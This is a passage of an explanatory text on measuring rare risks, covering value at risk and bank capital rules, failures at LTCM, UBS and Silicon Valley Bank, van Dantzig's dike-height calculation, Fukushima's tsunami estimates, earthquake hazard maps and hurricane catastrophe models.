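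The main measure was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio will not exceed on a stated share of days, usually 99%. At the 99% level, a bank with a one-day VaR of $50 million should expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. According to *Risk Mismanagement* (Nocera, 2009), analysts at JPMorgan developed VaR in the early 1990s, when the bank's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, could not tell whether the risks in different parts of the bank cancelled out or added up. VaR combined the risks of shares, bonds and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price) in a single dollar figure. The Basel Committee, which writes international banking rules, later let banks use their own VaR to decide how much capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any) to hold against trading losses. A bank with a lower VaR could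 hold less capital.

### Two portfolios with the same VaR

The simplest way to calculate VaR is historical simulation. A bank takes the price changes from each of, for example, the last 500 trading days, applies them to the portfolio it holds today, and ranks the 500 resulting profits and losses. The 99% VaR is the sixth-worst loss, because only five of the 500 days, or 1%, produced a larger one. The table gives the six worst days for two imaginary portfolios.

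| Day | Loss on portfolio A ($ million) | Loss on portfolio B ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 8 | 400 |
| Second worst | 7 | 70 |
| Third worst | 6.5 | 15 |
| Fourth worst | 6 | 9 |
| Fifth worst | 5.5 | 6 |
| Sixth worst (the 99% VaR) | 5 | 5 |

Both portfolios have a VaR of $5 million, but B's worst loss is 50 times A's. A bank can end up with a portfolio like B by selling insurance against a market crash, which brings in small, steady premiums until the crash comes. If the last 500 days were calm, B's large losses would not appear in the calculation. Marc Groz, a risk consultant, told Nocera that 2005 and 2006, the height of the housing bubble, were poor years to use for predicting 2007 and 2008.

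### How regulators check the models

Regulators back-test a VaR model by counting exceptions, the days on which the bank lost more than its VaR. An accurate 99% model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts banks into green, yellow and red zones by their number of exceptions. A bank with up to four is in the green zone, and regulators multiply its VaR by three to set its capital. With five to nine, it is in the yellow zone, and the multiplier rises to between 3.4 and 3.85 unless the bank can show that its model is sound. With ten or more, it is in the red zone, and the multiplier rises to four almost automatically.

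The Committee calculated how often models of different quality would land in each zone, assuming that exceptions on different days are independent:

| Share of days on which losses really stay within the VaR | Exceptions expected in 250 days | Green zone | Yellow zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |

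A model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should will still finish in the green zone in 44% of years. A stricter limit would catch more bad models but also penalise more good ones, so the Committee set two limits and left the yellow zone between them to supervisors' judgement. The Committee put the burden of proof on the bank, whereas NASA had expected Thiokol's engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe.

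Back-testing is a reasonable check on ordinary bad days, but it gives little warning of a crisis. By the rule of three, a year without exceptions shows only that they occur on fewer than about 1 day in 83. A portfolio that will ruin the bank on one day in 2,000 has an 88% chance of getting through a year without that day. The count also ignores the size of losses, so a $400 million loss on portfolio B is one exception, just like a $6 million loss. The Committee did tell supervisors to worry more about losses far above the VaR, but back-testing reveals these only after the bank has suffered them.

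### The dispute between Taleb and Jorion

Taleb attacked VaR before most of these rules took effect. In *The World According to Nassim Taleb* (1996), an interview with the magazine Derivatives Strategy, he said that engineers can rely on models because they can capture physical relationships very well, while models in the social sciences rest on strong assumptions. Philippe Jorion, a finance professor at the University of California at Irvine who wrote a textbook on VaR, defended the measure.

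Jorion (1996) pointed out in *Risk2* that a VaR figure has its own sampling error, because a different stretch of history would have given a different number. He still thought VaR indispensable, and wanted banks to supplement it with other methods. He argued that it would have exposed the danger in Orange County, California, which went bankrupt in 1994 after its treasurer borrowed heavily to bet on interest rates. He also thought that calculating VaR forces a firm to examine its exposures, and that this process may be as valuable as the number. Apostolakis defended PRA in much the same way.

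In his reply, *Against Value-at-Risk*, Taleb (1997) agreed with many of Jorion's points but wanted banks to suspend VaR altogether. He argued that nobody could estimate the chance of large losses well enough, because the volatility of prices is itself unstable and the error grows with every security added to the portfolio. He rejected the idea that a measure only has to work on average, because a risk manager's aim is to survive. He mentioned a trader who, according to Chicago legend, made $8 million in eight years and lost $80 million in eight minutes. Orange County's problem was leverage, the ratio of what an investor holds to the investor's own money. At ten to one, a 10% fall wipes the investor out, which can be worked out without estimating any probability.

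Taleb would have preferred risk managers to list crisis scenarios and the loss in each, without assigning probabilities. He also predicted that bankers would use VaR as an excuse, by claiming that nobody could have foreseen the events that caused their losses.

Taleb was more convincing about extreme losses, and Jorion was more convincing about the value of adding up a firm's exposures. Taleb's faith in traders' experience is harder to accept. He thought people learned more from active trading than from academic research, but traders also see few crises and can learn the wrong lesson from the last one. Bonds rose sharply in the crash of 1987, and traders who expected the same in the smaller crash of 1989 lost money. Taleb admitted he had been one of them.

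### Long-Term Capital Management

The following year, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) gave both men a test case. Its partners included two Nobel laureates in economics. It looked for pairs of similar bonds whose prices had drifted apart and bet that they would come back together. The profit on each bet was small, so the fund borrowed heavily to enlarge it. At the start of 1998 it had under $5 billion of its own and held about $125 billion of assets, so a 4% fall in their value would have ruined it. Rahl writes in *Value-at-Risk* that VaR was integral to the fund's strategy. The fund used variance as its measure of risk and tried to earn the highest return for the least variance.

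In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its domestic debt. Investors sold risky bonds and bought safe ones, so the prices LTCM had expected to converge moved further apart in many markets at once. The fund lost over $4 billion within months. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together the fund's main creditors, and 14 of them put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

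*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recalls that at least two of the partners called this a "10 sigma" event, a move of ten standard deviations, as though that excused them. Under a bell curve, a loss that large has a chance of about 1 in 10^23. Under one heavy-tailed distribution of the same scale, the chance is 1 in 203. By Bayes' rule, someone who gave this alternative only one chance in ten billion before the loss should have favoured it by about 65 billion to one afterwards. The calculation assumes that these are the only two possibilities, so it cannot show that this particular heavy tail is the right one, but it does show that a ten-sigma loss is strong evidence against the bell curve used to measure it.

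Some critics also argued that when prices fall, measured risk rises, so banks with VaR limits may all sell at once and push prices down further. *VAR "not to blame" for 1998 crisis, says leading academic* (2002) reports that Jorion studied the capital charges of commercial banks in 1998 and found no evidence that they had destabilised markets.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

Taleb's prediction about alibis came true again in August 2007. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, announced that one of the bank's hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since January. He explained that the bank had seen moves of 25 standard deviations on several consecutive days. One commentator took this to mean something that happens once in 100,000 years. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out how long one would really have to wait if daily losses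 followed a bell curve, with 250 trading days in a year:

| Size of loss, in standard deviations | Average wait for one such day |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years |
| 4 | 126 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years |
| 6 | 4 million years |
| 7 | 3 billion years |
| 8 | 6 trillion years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10^135 years |

An eight-sigma (eight-standard-deviation) day would not be expected even once in the time since the Big Bang. Dowd and colleagues suggest that a firm with several 25-sigma days in a row is either extremely unlucky or incompetent, and they clearly consider incompetence the more likely explanation.

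They also argue that heavy tails would make no practical difference, because the event would remain practically impossible even if its probability were 10^100 times higher. That is true of only some distributions. Under the heavy-tailed distribution in Taleb's LTCM example, a move of 25 units comes about once in 1,250 trading days, or five years. Most researchers who study share prices find tails less heavy than that, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of distribution. Goldman's analysts probably also used too small a standard deviation. If they estimated it from calm years and volatility then rose fivefold, their 25-sigma day was really a five-sigma day. Volatile days tend to follow one another, which would explain why several came in a row.

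### UBS and the positions that did not count

UBS had 16 exceptions to its 99% VaR in the third quarter of 2007, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. An accurate model would have produced about 0.6. Credit Suisse had seven. Bear Stearns, which used a 95% VaR, had ten when about three would have been normal.

The 16 exceptions were UBS's first since 1998. From January 1999 to September 2007, about 2,200 trading days, an accurate model would have produced about 22 exceptions. So UBS's model was acceptable on average, and even slightly overstated the risk. But it had overstated the risk for more than eight years and then greatly understated it for three months. Regulators assumed in back-testing that exceptions were independent, but these came together, when the bank was least able to bear them.

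UBS wrote off about $42.8 billion between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) investigated why. About half of the loss came from securities that UBS had assembled from American mortgage bonds. Investors in such a security take losses in a fixed order, and those in the top layer, called "super senior", lose money only after everyone below them has lost their whole investment. Rating agencies gave this layer their highest grade, AAA, but it paid so little interest that UBS had trouble selling it and kept about $50 billion of it.

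UBS's risk managers regarded these holdings as "VaR neutral", so they left them out of the main internal risk reports. They also left out positions they considered fully hedged, even where the hedge covered only the first 2–4% of losses. The bank's senior managers therefore did not know the size of its exposure until August 2007. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission notes that a simple ceiling on total holdings would have made up for this weakness, but most business lines had none. In March 2007 a risk committee had rejected a request for hard limits on the size of the balance sheet.

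Judgement failed at UBS as well. The bank's staff had considered harsher assumptions for its models but discarded them as unrealistic. Its research analysts published plenty of information suggesting that the mortgage market was getting worse, though they did not expect AAA securities to suffer.

### Ten small losses at Goldman Sachs

Every day, Goldman Sachs recorded the current market price of almost everything it held. In December 2006 its mortgage business lost money for ten days in a row. The amounts were small, but Viniar called a meeting of about 15 traders and risk managers. Nocera reports that they spent three hours reviewing every position, their VaR figures and other models, and discussing how the market "felt". In *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, Viniar recalled that they reached no firm conclusion about where the market was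 heading. They decided to reduce their exposure anyway, by selling some mortgage securities and hedging others.

The daily record of profit and loss prompted the meeting, and experienced people then decided what to do. Measurement and judgement worked well together here because the losses were early, small and visible. The bank could see, without estimating the chance of a housing crash, that it was losing money in a way it did not understand. At UBS, by contrast, the AAA rating and the VaR calculation hid the corresponding position.

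Viniar told the senators that Goldman had not been betting against the market. The Senate report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that Goldman went from a net holding of $6 billion in subprime mortgage assets in December 2006 to a net bet of about $10 billion against mortgages in February 2007, and later built a second such bet. Goldman therefore went well beyond reducing its risk. The story also reflects some selection, because journalists asked Goldman about that meeting only after it had avoided the losses. Other banks may have held similar meetings and drawn the wrong conclusion.

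Goldman got mixed guidance from VaR, which can make a hedge look most dangerous just when it is paying off. Varma, in *Levin-Coburn Report and Goldman Risk Management*, describes a $9 billion bet against AAA mortgage securities whose VaR was at first so small that hardly anyone paid attention to it. When prices collapsed in 2007, the bet became very profitable but also volatile, so its VaR rose. According to a press report quoted by Salmon in *VaR*, Goldman's executives ordered mortgage traders to cut such bets by as much as half because their VaR was soaring.

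### A simple ratio against complex risk weights

Regulators also had to decide whether a bank had enough capital overall, including for its ordinary loans. The main rule used a risk-weighted ratio, which divides capital by the bank's assets after weighting each asset by its risk. Under the Basel II rules, agreed in 2004, large banks could calculate many of these weights with their own models. The alternative, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total unweighted assets, so a dollar of government bonds counts the same as a dollar of subprime loans.

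*Taking uncertainty seriously*, a Bank of England paper (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014), compared how well measures of bank capital would have predicted failure in the crisis. It covered 116 banks in 25 countries, nearly all banks with more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. The leverage ratio (capital divided by total assets) at that date was better than the risk-weighted ratio at distinguishing banks that later failed or needed rescuing from those that survived. At the end of 2006, for example, UBS's core capital was nearly 12% of its risk-weighted assets, about three times the international minimum, but less than 2% of its total assets. The Swiss government had to support the bank in 2008.

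Throwing information away can improve a prediction because each risk weight is an estimate, often based on a few years of data without a crisis in them, and every estimate adds error. The leverage ratio is crude, but it requires no such estimates. Aikman and colleagues find that simple methods can beat complex ones at setting capital requirements, particularly when data are scarce, but do not claim that they always will. Their test is limited because all 116 banks went through the same crisis, which makes the study closer to one observation than to 116. SUERF (2023), a policy brief from a European network of financial economists, uses similar reasoning to argue for simpler regulation, and calls the final version of the Basel III rules a welcome step towards it.

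### When a measure becomes a target

The leverage ratio had another advantage in 2006 because many of the banks in the study faced no binding limit on it and had little reason to manage it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once the authorities use them for control. People usually shorten this to the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

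This can happen without any cheating. For example, a trader might choose among 200 bonds that pay the same interest and each have a true risk of 2 units. Random errors in the bank's model put half of the bonds at 1 unit and the other half at 3. A trader with a limit of 100 units of measured risk earns the most by buying the 100 bonds rated at 1, which have 200 units of true risk in total. The model is right on average across all 200 bonds, but it understates the portfolio's risk by half because the limit rewards traders for choosing bonds whose risk the model underestimates.

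At UBS, super senior securities added almost nothing to VaR and required little capital, so traders could hold very large amounts and profit from a very thin margin. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that the traders had knowingly taken incalculable risks to increase their bonuses. They believed the positions were safe because of their high credit ratings and low VaR.

A limit on the leverage ratio has the same weakness. If a safe asset and a risky one require equal capital, a bank at its limit will earn more by choosing the risky one. Regulators now generally use both ratios, so that a bank cannot satisfy the rules by exploiting the errors of one of them.

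### Silicon Valley Bank changes an assumption

Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology companies, took in a flood of deposits in 2020 and 2021 and put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. The borrowers were almost certain not to default, but fixed-rate bonds lose value when interest rates rise.

The bank had a model for this risk and limits on the result. The model offset the fall in the value of the bonds with a gain on the deposits, because deposits are more valuable to a bank when rates are high, as long as depositors leave their money there at low interest. The size of that gain depends on how long depositors are likely to stay. For example, an imaginary bank has $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of capital. If rates rise by two percentage points and the bonds lose 5% of their value for each point, the bank loses $10 billion.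 If its managers treat the deposits as one-year money, they can count a gain of about $1.8 billion, and the net loss is 82% of capital. If they treat the deposits as three-year money, the gain is $5.4 billion and the net loss is 46%, without the bank selling any bonds.

According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its failure, Silicon Valley Bank had repeatedly breached its limits on interest-rate risk. In April 2022 its managers responded by assuming that deposits would stay longer. Little evidence supported this assumption, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk. The managers were more worried that falling rates would reduce the bank's income, so they also removed hedges that would have protected it if rates rose. Rates rose steeply, and by the end of 2022 the bonds that the bank intended to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their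 value in its accounts, a gap almost as large as its total capital. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Here the measure indicated a risk, and the managers used their judgement to overrule it. NASA did much the same when it redefined what counted as a failed turbine blade. The simple leverage rule would not have helped either, because the bank's leverage ratio was about 8%, which looked healthy only because the accounting rules let it leave the losses on those bonds out of its capital.

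### What replaced VaR, and where the rules stand in 2026

The Basel Committee first required banks to add a second VaR, calculated from a period of crisis. It then decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. In the table of imaginary portfolios, the average of the five worst days is $6.6 million for A and $100 million for B, so expected shortfall shows a difference that VaR misses. The Committee's version averages the worst 2.5% of days. For losses that follow a bell curve, this gives nearly the same figure as the 99% VaR (2.34 standard deviations instead of 2.33), but for a heavy-tailed portfolio it can be much higher.

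Expected shortfall still cannot include a loss that is missing from the data. It also depends on the size of a few extreme losses, which Taleb's Pareto example showed to be very hard to estimate. Checking it is harder than checking VaR because regulators have to judge how large the losses were as well as count them, so they still back-test with VaR. The newer penalty table from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, keeps the 1996 limits of five and ten exceptions, with multipliers from 1.5 to 2.

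Countries have been slow to adopt the new rules, although Canada and Japan now have. The European Union postponed them to January 2027, and Britain chose the same date but gave banks that use their own models until 2028. American regulators published a draft in 2023 but began rewriting it after banks objected. As a result, many of the world's largest banks still use VaR in 2026 to calculate the capital they need to cover trading losses. Basel III also added a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. The United States set a higher minimum for its largest banks but relaxed it from April 2026, partly because it discouraged them from holding safe government bonds.

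The other main replacement is the stress test, in which a bank or its regulator calculates the losses in a specified crisis, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices. This is close to what Taleb asked for in 1997, since it does not require a probability for the crisis, but someone must still choose which crisis to test. UBS ran stress tests before 2007, and the real shocks were far larger than any it had tested. The severe scenarios that the Federal Reserve published in 2022 and early 2023 had short-term interest rates near zero, so even if Silicon Valley Bank had taken those tests, they would not have covered the rise in rates that led to its failure.

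The Federal Reserve uses the results of its stress test to set large banks' capital requirements, so the test has become a target for banks too. Banks complained that they could not see the test's models, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish them and to invite comments on the scenarios in advance. Outsiders could then find mistakes in the models, but banks could also work out which assets the models treat too leniently and buy more of them.

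## Estimating floods, earthquakes, storms and asteroid impacts

Natural hazards are hard to estimate mainly because the largest events come centuries apart, while reliable measurements rarely go back much more than a hundred years. Storms and earthquakes at least do not respond to risk models, whereas bank traders can shift their money into investments whose risk a model underestimates.

On 1 February 1953 a storm drove the North Sea over the dikes of the south-western Netherlands. The sea broke through in 67 places and flooded over 150,000 hectares, killing more than 1,800 people. Until then, dikes were usually built three feet higher than the highest flood on record, according to *Optimization of multiple storm surge risk mitigation strategies* (2018). The 1953 flood was far higher than any previously recorded. The government set up a committee of engineers, the Delta Commission, which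 asked mathematicians in Amsterdam to help decide how high the new dikes should be. Van Dantzig explains their method in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956).

### How high to build a dike

In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder had studied the high tides at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, and found that their frequency fell by a constant factor with each extra centimetre of height. Van Dantzig wrote this as

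p(h) = p₀ e^(−α(h − H₀))

Here p(h) is the chance that the sea will exceed height h in a given year, H₀ is the height of the present dikes, p₀ is the yearly chance that the sea will exceed them, and α sets how fast the chance falls as h rises. The "halving height", ln 2/α, is the extra dike height that halves the yearly chance of a flood. If it is 25 cm, each 25 cm added to the dikes halves that chance again.

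He assumed that a dike gives complete protection until the water rises above it, after which everything behind it is lost. If the property is worth V, the expected loss is p × V a year. To cover all future losses, the country would have to set aside that sum divided by r, the interest rate minus the rate at which wealth grows. Raising the dike by X metres costs k per metre, plus a fixed sum that does not affect the choice of height. The cost to minimise is therefore

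kX + (p₀V/r) e^(−αX)

and it is lowest when

X = (1/α) ln(p₀Vα / rk)

The table uses figures from van Dantzig's article: property worth 10 billion guilders, a cost of 42 million guilders per metre, and an r of 2%. In the article, the present dikes are 4.25 metres high, and the sea has a 0.38% chance of exceeding them each year. The halving height is 25 cm.

| Dike height (metres) | Yearly chance of a flood | Cost of raising the dike (million guilders) | Expected future losses (million guilders) | Total (million guilders) |
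|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 | 1 in 260 | 0 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 5.25 | 1 in 4,200 | 42 | 118.8 | 160.8 |
| 5.75 | 1 in 17,000 | 63 | 29.7 | 92.7 |
| 6.00 | 1 in 34,000 | 73.5 | 14.8 | 88.3 |
| 6.25 | 1 in 67,000 | 84 | 7.4 | 91.4 |
| 6.75 | 1 in 270,000 | 105 | 1.9 | 106.9 |

The best dike height is about 6 metres. Van Dantzig's full calculation also allowed for the dikes sinking relative to the sea, by perhaps 70 cm a century. When he gave every uncertain quantity its least favourable reasonable value, he got 6.73 metres. He thought that combination too pessimistic and considered roughly 6 metres safe enough.

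### Extrapolating from fifty years of tides

Wemelsfelder's data covered only the 50 years from 1888 to 1937, so they could not be used to measure directly the frequency of a flood expected once in 34,000 years, a period almost 700 times longer. The highest floods in the data also lay above his line, which suggested that they came from a different type of storm. When van Dantzig's colleagues analysed only storms that followed a particular range of paths, their estimate of the halving height rose from 21 cm to 25 cm.

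Those 4 cm greatly change the probability. Suppose the sea exceeds a certain level once in ten years, which fifty years of data can establish reasonably well, and a dike stands 2.5 metres above that level. The sea will overtop the dike about once in 38,000 years if the halving height is 21 cm, but about once in 10,000 years if it is 25 cm.

They matter much less to the decision. In the table's example, a halving height of 21 cm lowers the best height only from 6 metres to about 5.8. A dike 75 cm too high costs about 19 million guilders more than the best one, compared with about 72 million more for a dike 75 cm too low, so an engineer who distrusts the estimate has good reason to build higher. This supports Paté-Cornell's view that an analysis can guide a decision even if its headline probability is wrong by a large factor.

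The calculation is less robust if the line itself bends beyond the data. Van Dantzig admitted there were no grounds for assuming it would hold in the long run. Friction might make extreme floods rarer than the line implies, and an unfamiliar kind of storm might make them more common. He tried two other curves, but one fitted badly and the other was no better. The Dutch coast has had no comparable flood since 1953, but by the rule of three, those 73 years show only that the yearly chance is below about 1 in 24.

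Van Dantzig was unwilling to put a price on a life, and suggested multiplying V by some factor to cover both deaths and the disruption a flood causes. In his model, doubling V raises the best height by exactly one halving height, or 25 cm in the example. He wrote that the responsible authorities, not scientists, had to choose this factor, and that scientists already make part of the decision for them when they choose the uncertain constants. The Delta Commission later set a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year for central Holland. On van Dantzig's fitted line for Hook of Holland, that corresponds to a height of about 5 metres, a metre less than he had thought reasonable.

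His formula stayed in use for decades. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, the Dutch economist Eijgenraam points out that it returns the dikes to the same flood probability after every improvement, so the expected loss grows if the property behind them gains value. He shows that, under some conditions, it is better to keep the expected loss within fixed limits, which requires the flood probability to fall as the country gets richer.

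### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

Japan has much longer written records than the tide data van Dantzig used, but they were still too short to estimate the risk of an earthquake like that of 11 March 2011. The national hazard map showed relatively low hazard along the Tohoku coast, in the north-east. Its makers had assumed that the offshore fault would break one section at a time. Instead, several broke together, causing a magnitude 9.1 earthquake.

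The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had revised its tsunami estimates for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant several times. The reactor buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above the reference sea level, and their seawater pumps stood on ground 4 metres above it. The table draws on the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, and on *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

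| Year | Basis of the estimate | Highest wave (metres) | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Wave observed at a nearby port after Chile's 1960 earthquake | 3.1 | Used it for the original design |
| 2002 | Standard method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 | Raised the pumps |
| 2008 | An earthquake like that of 1896, moved to the sea off Fukushima | 15.7 | Asked for further study |
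| 2008 | A reconstruction of the Jogan tsunami of the year 869 | 9.2 | Asked for further study |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 | Raised the pumps again |

The civil engineers' method relied on tsunamis with reliable height records, which limited it to the last 300 or 400 years. The Investigation Committee found that the society's experts had discussed the possibility of a higher wave but left both that possibility and the method's limits out of the published version. The method also did not include an earthquake at the offshore trench directly facing the plant.

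In 2002 a Japanese government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench. TEPCO acknowledges this in its own account. The Japan Times (2018) reports court testimony that the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to simulate a powerful tsunami nine years before the Fukushima disaster, and that the company refused.

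In 2006 TEPCO's engineers presented a trial calculation estimating that a tsunami above 10 metres would reach the plant between once in 100,000 years and once in a million years. According to the IAEA, the company did not regard this as the actual frequency. It had reason to be cautious, because a small chance of model error would have changed the answer. Suppose the estimate was 1 in 100,000 a year, but there was a 10% chance that the method had missed a source of large tsunamis and the true rate was 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues' formula then gives an overall chance of about 1 in 9,000 a year, which is above the US regulator's limit for core damage from all causes together.

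In 2008 TEPCO calculated how high a tsunami would reach at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant if an earthquake struck at the trench offshore. Nobody had a model of such an earthquake, so TEPCO's engineers used a model of an 1896 earthquake from more than 100 kilometres further north and shifted its location south. The calculated wave reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, well above the ground on which the buildings stood.

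TEPCO's managers regarded the result as hypothetical. No magnitude 8 earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima, and for that reason a Cabinet Office disaster council had decided in 2007 not to plan for one. The managers asked the civil engineers to review the assumptions, and in August 2010 they set up an internal group to look at countermeasures. They did nothing to protect the plant while they waited. TEPCO showed its trial results to the regulator in early March 2011, days before a wave of more than 15 metres flooded the site and cut off the power for cooling. More than 110,000 people had to leave their homes.

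The close match between the 2008 figure and the real wave was partly luck. The 2011 earthquake released over twenty times as much energy as a magnitude 8.2 earthquake would, and the IAEA explains that several sets of waves happened to reach Fukushima Daiichi almost in step and reinforced one another. Nobody had foreseen that. The calculation was still an adequate warning, because the plant could not survive a wave much above 10 metres, whatever caused it.

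Official bodies have reached different judgements about TEPCO and the regulator. The Investigation Committee thought they should have acted, because historical records of tsunamis are short and a single wave could disable many safety systems at once. A parliamentary inquiry called the accident a "profoundly man-made disaster" that people could and should have foreseen, according to IBTimes UK's *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*. But the Supreme Court of Japan, in *2021(Ju)342* (2022), ruled that the state did not owe compensation for failing to order protective measures. The majority reasoned that a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a wider range of directions.

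TEPCO's doubts about the 15.7-metre figure were reasonable, but they did not justify leaving the plant unprotected during the review. Waterproof doors, or a spare generator on higher ground, would have cost far less than a sea wall and would have been useful against a wave from any direction. Another company took this approach at the Tokai Daini plant, further south, where it decided after a 2007 reassessment to build a wall around its seawater pumps. The work was unfinished in 2011, but enough pumps survived to cool the reactor. TEPCO's managers, like NASA's before the *Challenger* launch, wanted proof of danger before changing their plans.

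### Testing earthquake hazard maps

An earthquake hazard map usually shows, for each place, a level of shaking that earthquakes have a stated chance of exceeding, such as 10% in 50 years. Engineers use these maps to decide how strong buildings must be. After 2011 some seismologists asked whether the maps had ever worked.

Robert Geller, a seismologist in Tokyo, found that every earthquake since 1979 that had killed ten or more people in Japan struck an area that the national map showed as low hazard. EARTH Magazine's *Assessing how well earthquake hazard maps work* reproduces his comparison. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, add examples from other countries, including the earthquakes in Wenchuan, China, in 2008 and Haiti in 2010. They argue that the record of large earthquakes is nearly always too short to show where and how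 often they occur, so mapmakers have to fill the gaps with their own preconceptions. Stein and Friedrich (2014) describe an even larger miss in Christchurch, New Zealand, where a 2011 earthquake shook the city much harder than the forecast maximum for the next 10,000 years.

Mapmakers can reply that one event cannot refute a probability estimate. Even if a map is perfect, shaking with a 10% chance in 50 years should occur at about a tenth of places in that time. If the world had 1,000 cities the size of Christchurch with independent risks, one of them should experience its 10,000-year shaking about every ten years. Arthur Frankel of the US Geological Survey published a critical response, *Comment on “Why earthquake hazard maps often fail”* (2013). Stein, in *Bad Maps or Bad Luck*, accepts that such events could be rare exceptions that reveal little about a map's quality.

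Geller's comparison also has a selection problem. People in areas marked as low hazard have less reason to build strongly, so an earthquake of a given size is likely to kill more of them. Counting only deadly earthquakes therefore selects places where the map understated the hazard, much as judging forecasters only on disasters favours those who always predict disaster. But if, as the reply implies, no single earthquake can count against a map, the mapmakers need some other way to show that it is better than guesswork.

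Stein, Geller and Liu suggest comparing earthquake hazard maps with simple alternatives, such as a map that gives the whole region the same hazard. Stein later did this with other colleagues, using about 510 years of records of shaking in Japan. Japan's maps did worse than a uniform map when judged by whether shaking had exceeded the mapped level at the expected share of places. They did better when judged by how close the mapped levels were to the strongest shaking at each place. The maps therefore contained information about which places shake hardest, but were poorly calibrated overall. The comparison was biased towards Japan's maps, because the mapmakers had used some of the same earthquakes to draw them.

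The dispute has continued. Mulargia et al. (2017) add the 1988 Spitak earthquake in Armenia to the list of earthquakes that struck where experts had seriously underestimated the danger.

### Hurricane Andrew and catastrophe models

Insurers have a stronger incentive than most to estimate disasters correctly, because they lose money when they get it wrong. Before 1992, many American insurers still priced hurricane cover mainly from the claims of the previous few decades. No major hurricane had hit south-east Florida since 1965, and the state's population had more than doubled since then. A 1986 industry study used two $7 billion hurricanes as its extreme case.

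Hurricane Andrew crossed southern Florida on 24 August 1992. It cost insurers about $15.5 billion and, by the usual count, bankrupted eleven of them. Karen Clark, whose company had been building computer models of hurricanes since 1987, told insurers within hours that their losses might exceed $13 billion. Many did not believe her, but they began to buy such models after the claims came in.

A catastrophe model has four parts. The first is an event set, a catalogue of thousands of simulated storms, each with a yearly probability. The hazard part calculates the wind speed or water depth at every insured building in each storm. The vulnerability part estimates how much damage that does to each type of building. The last part applies the terms of the insurance policies to calculate the insurer's loss from that damage.

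For example, an imaginary insurer covers 10,000 houses on one coast, each worth $200,000, or $2 billion in all. A real event set would be far longer, but three storms are enough to show the method:

| Storm | Yearly chance | Share of value destroyed | Loss ($ million) | Average cost per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in 10 | 1% | 20 | 2 |
| Strong | 1 in 50 | 10% | 200 | 4 |
| Extreme | 1 in 250 | 40% | 800 | 3.2 |

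The insurer needs $9.2 million a year, or $920 per house, to cover its average losses. It also needs enough capital or reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy for themselves) to survive an $800 million loss. An insurer that looked only at the last 20 years would have a 62% chance of finding neither a strong nor an extreme storm. If it found neither, it would charge around $200 per house and probably make a profit for years before going bankrupt.

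Hurricane modelling helps because it splits the problem into parts that people can study separately, as engineers do with fault trees, even though it creates no new data about extreme storms. Weather records show how often hurricanes form and what paths they take, physics limits how the wind spreads from the centre, and damage surveys show how roofs fail. Insurers can also update the list of houses every year, so Florida's population growth no longer makes past claims misleading.

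Competing models agree fairly well on the cost of a storm that has already happened. After Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022, CoreLogic estimated the insured loss at $28–47 billion, Verisk at $42–57 billion, Karen Clark's later company at about $63 billion, and RMS at $53–74 billion. The midpoint of the highest range was 1.7 times that of the lowest, though the firms did not all count the same kinds of loss. Later estimates were mostly between $50 billion and $65 billion. By contrast, estimates from the teams that studied the ammonia store sometimes differed by factors of thousands.

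But the ammonia teams were estimating how often accidents would happen, while the hurricane firms already knew Ian's path and wind speed. The firms' agreement supports the hazard and vulnerability parts of their models, but not the yearly probabilities in the event sets. The firms derive those probabilities from much the same historical record, so they could agree on them and all be wrong.

A change that RMS made in 2006 shows how uncertain the probabilities are. After the destructive hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, the company replaced the long-run average hurricane frequency with a forecast for the next five years, based partly on the opinions of a small panel of scientists. This raised expected losses in Florida and along the Gulf coast by about 40%. No hurricane hit Florida again until 2016, and no major hurricane hit the United States until 2017.

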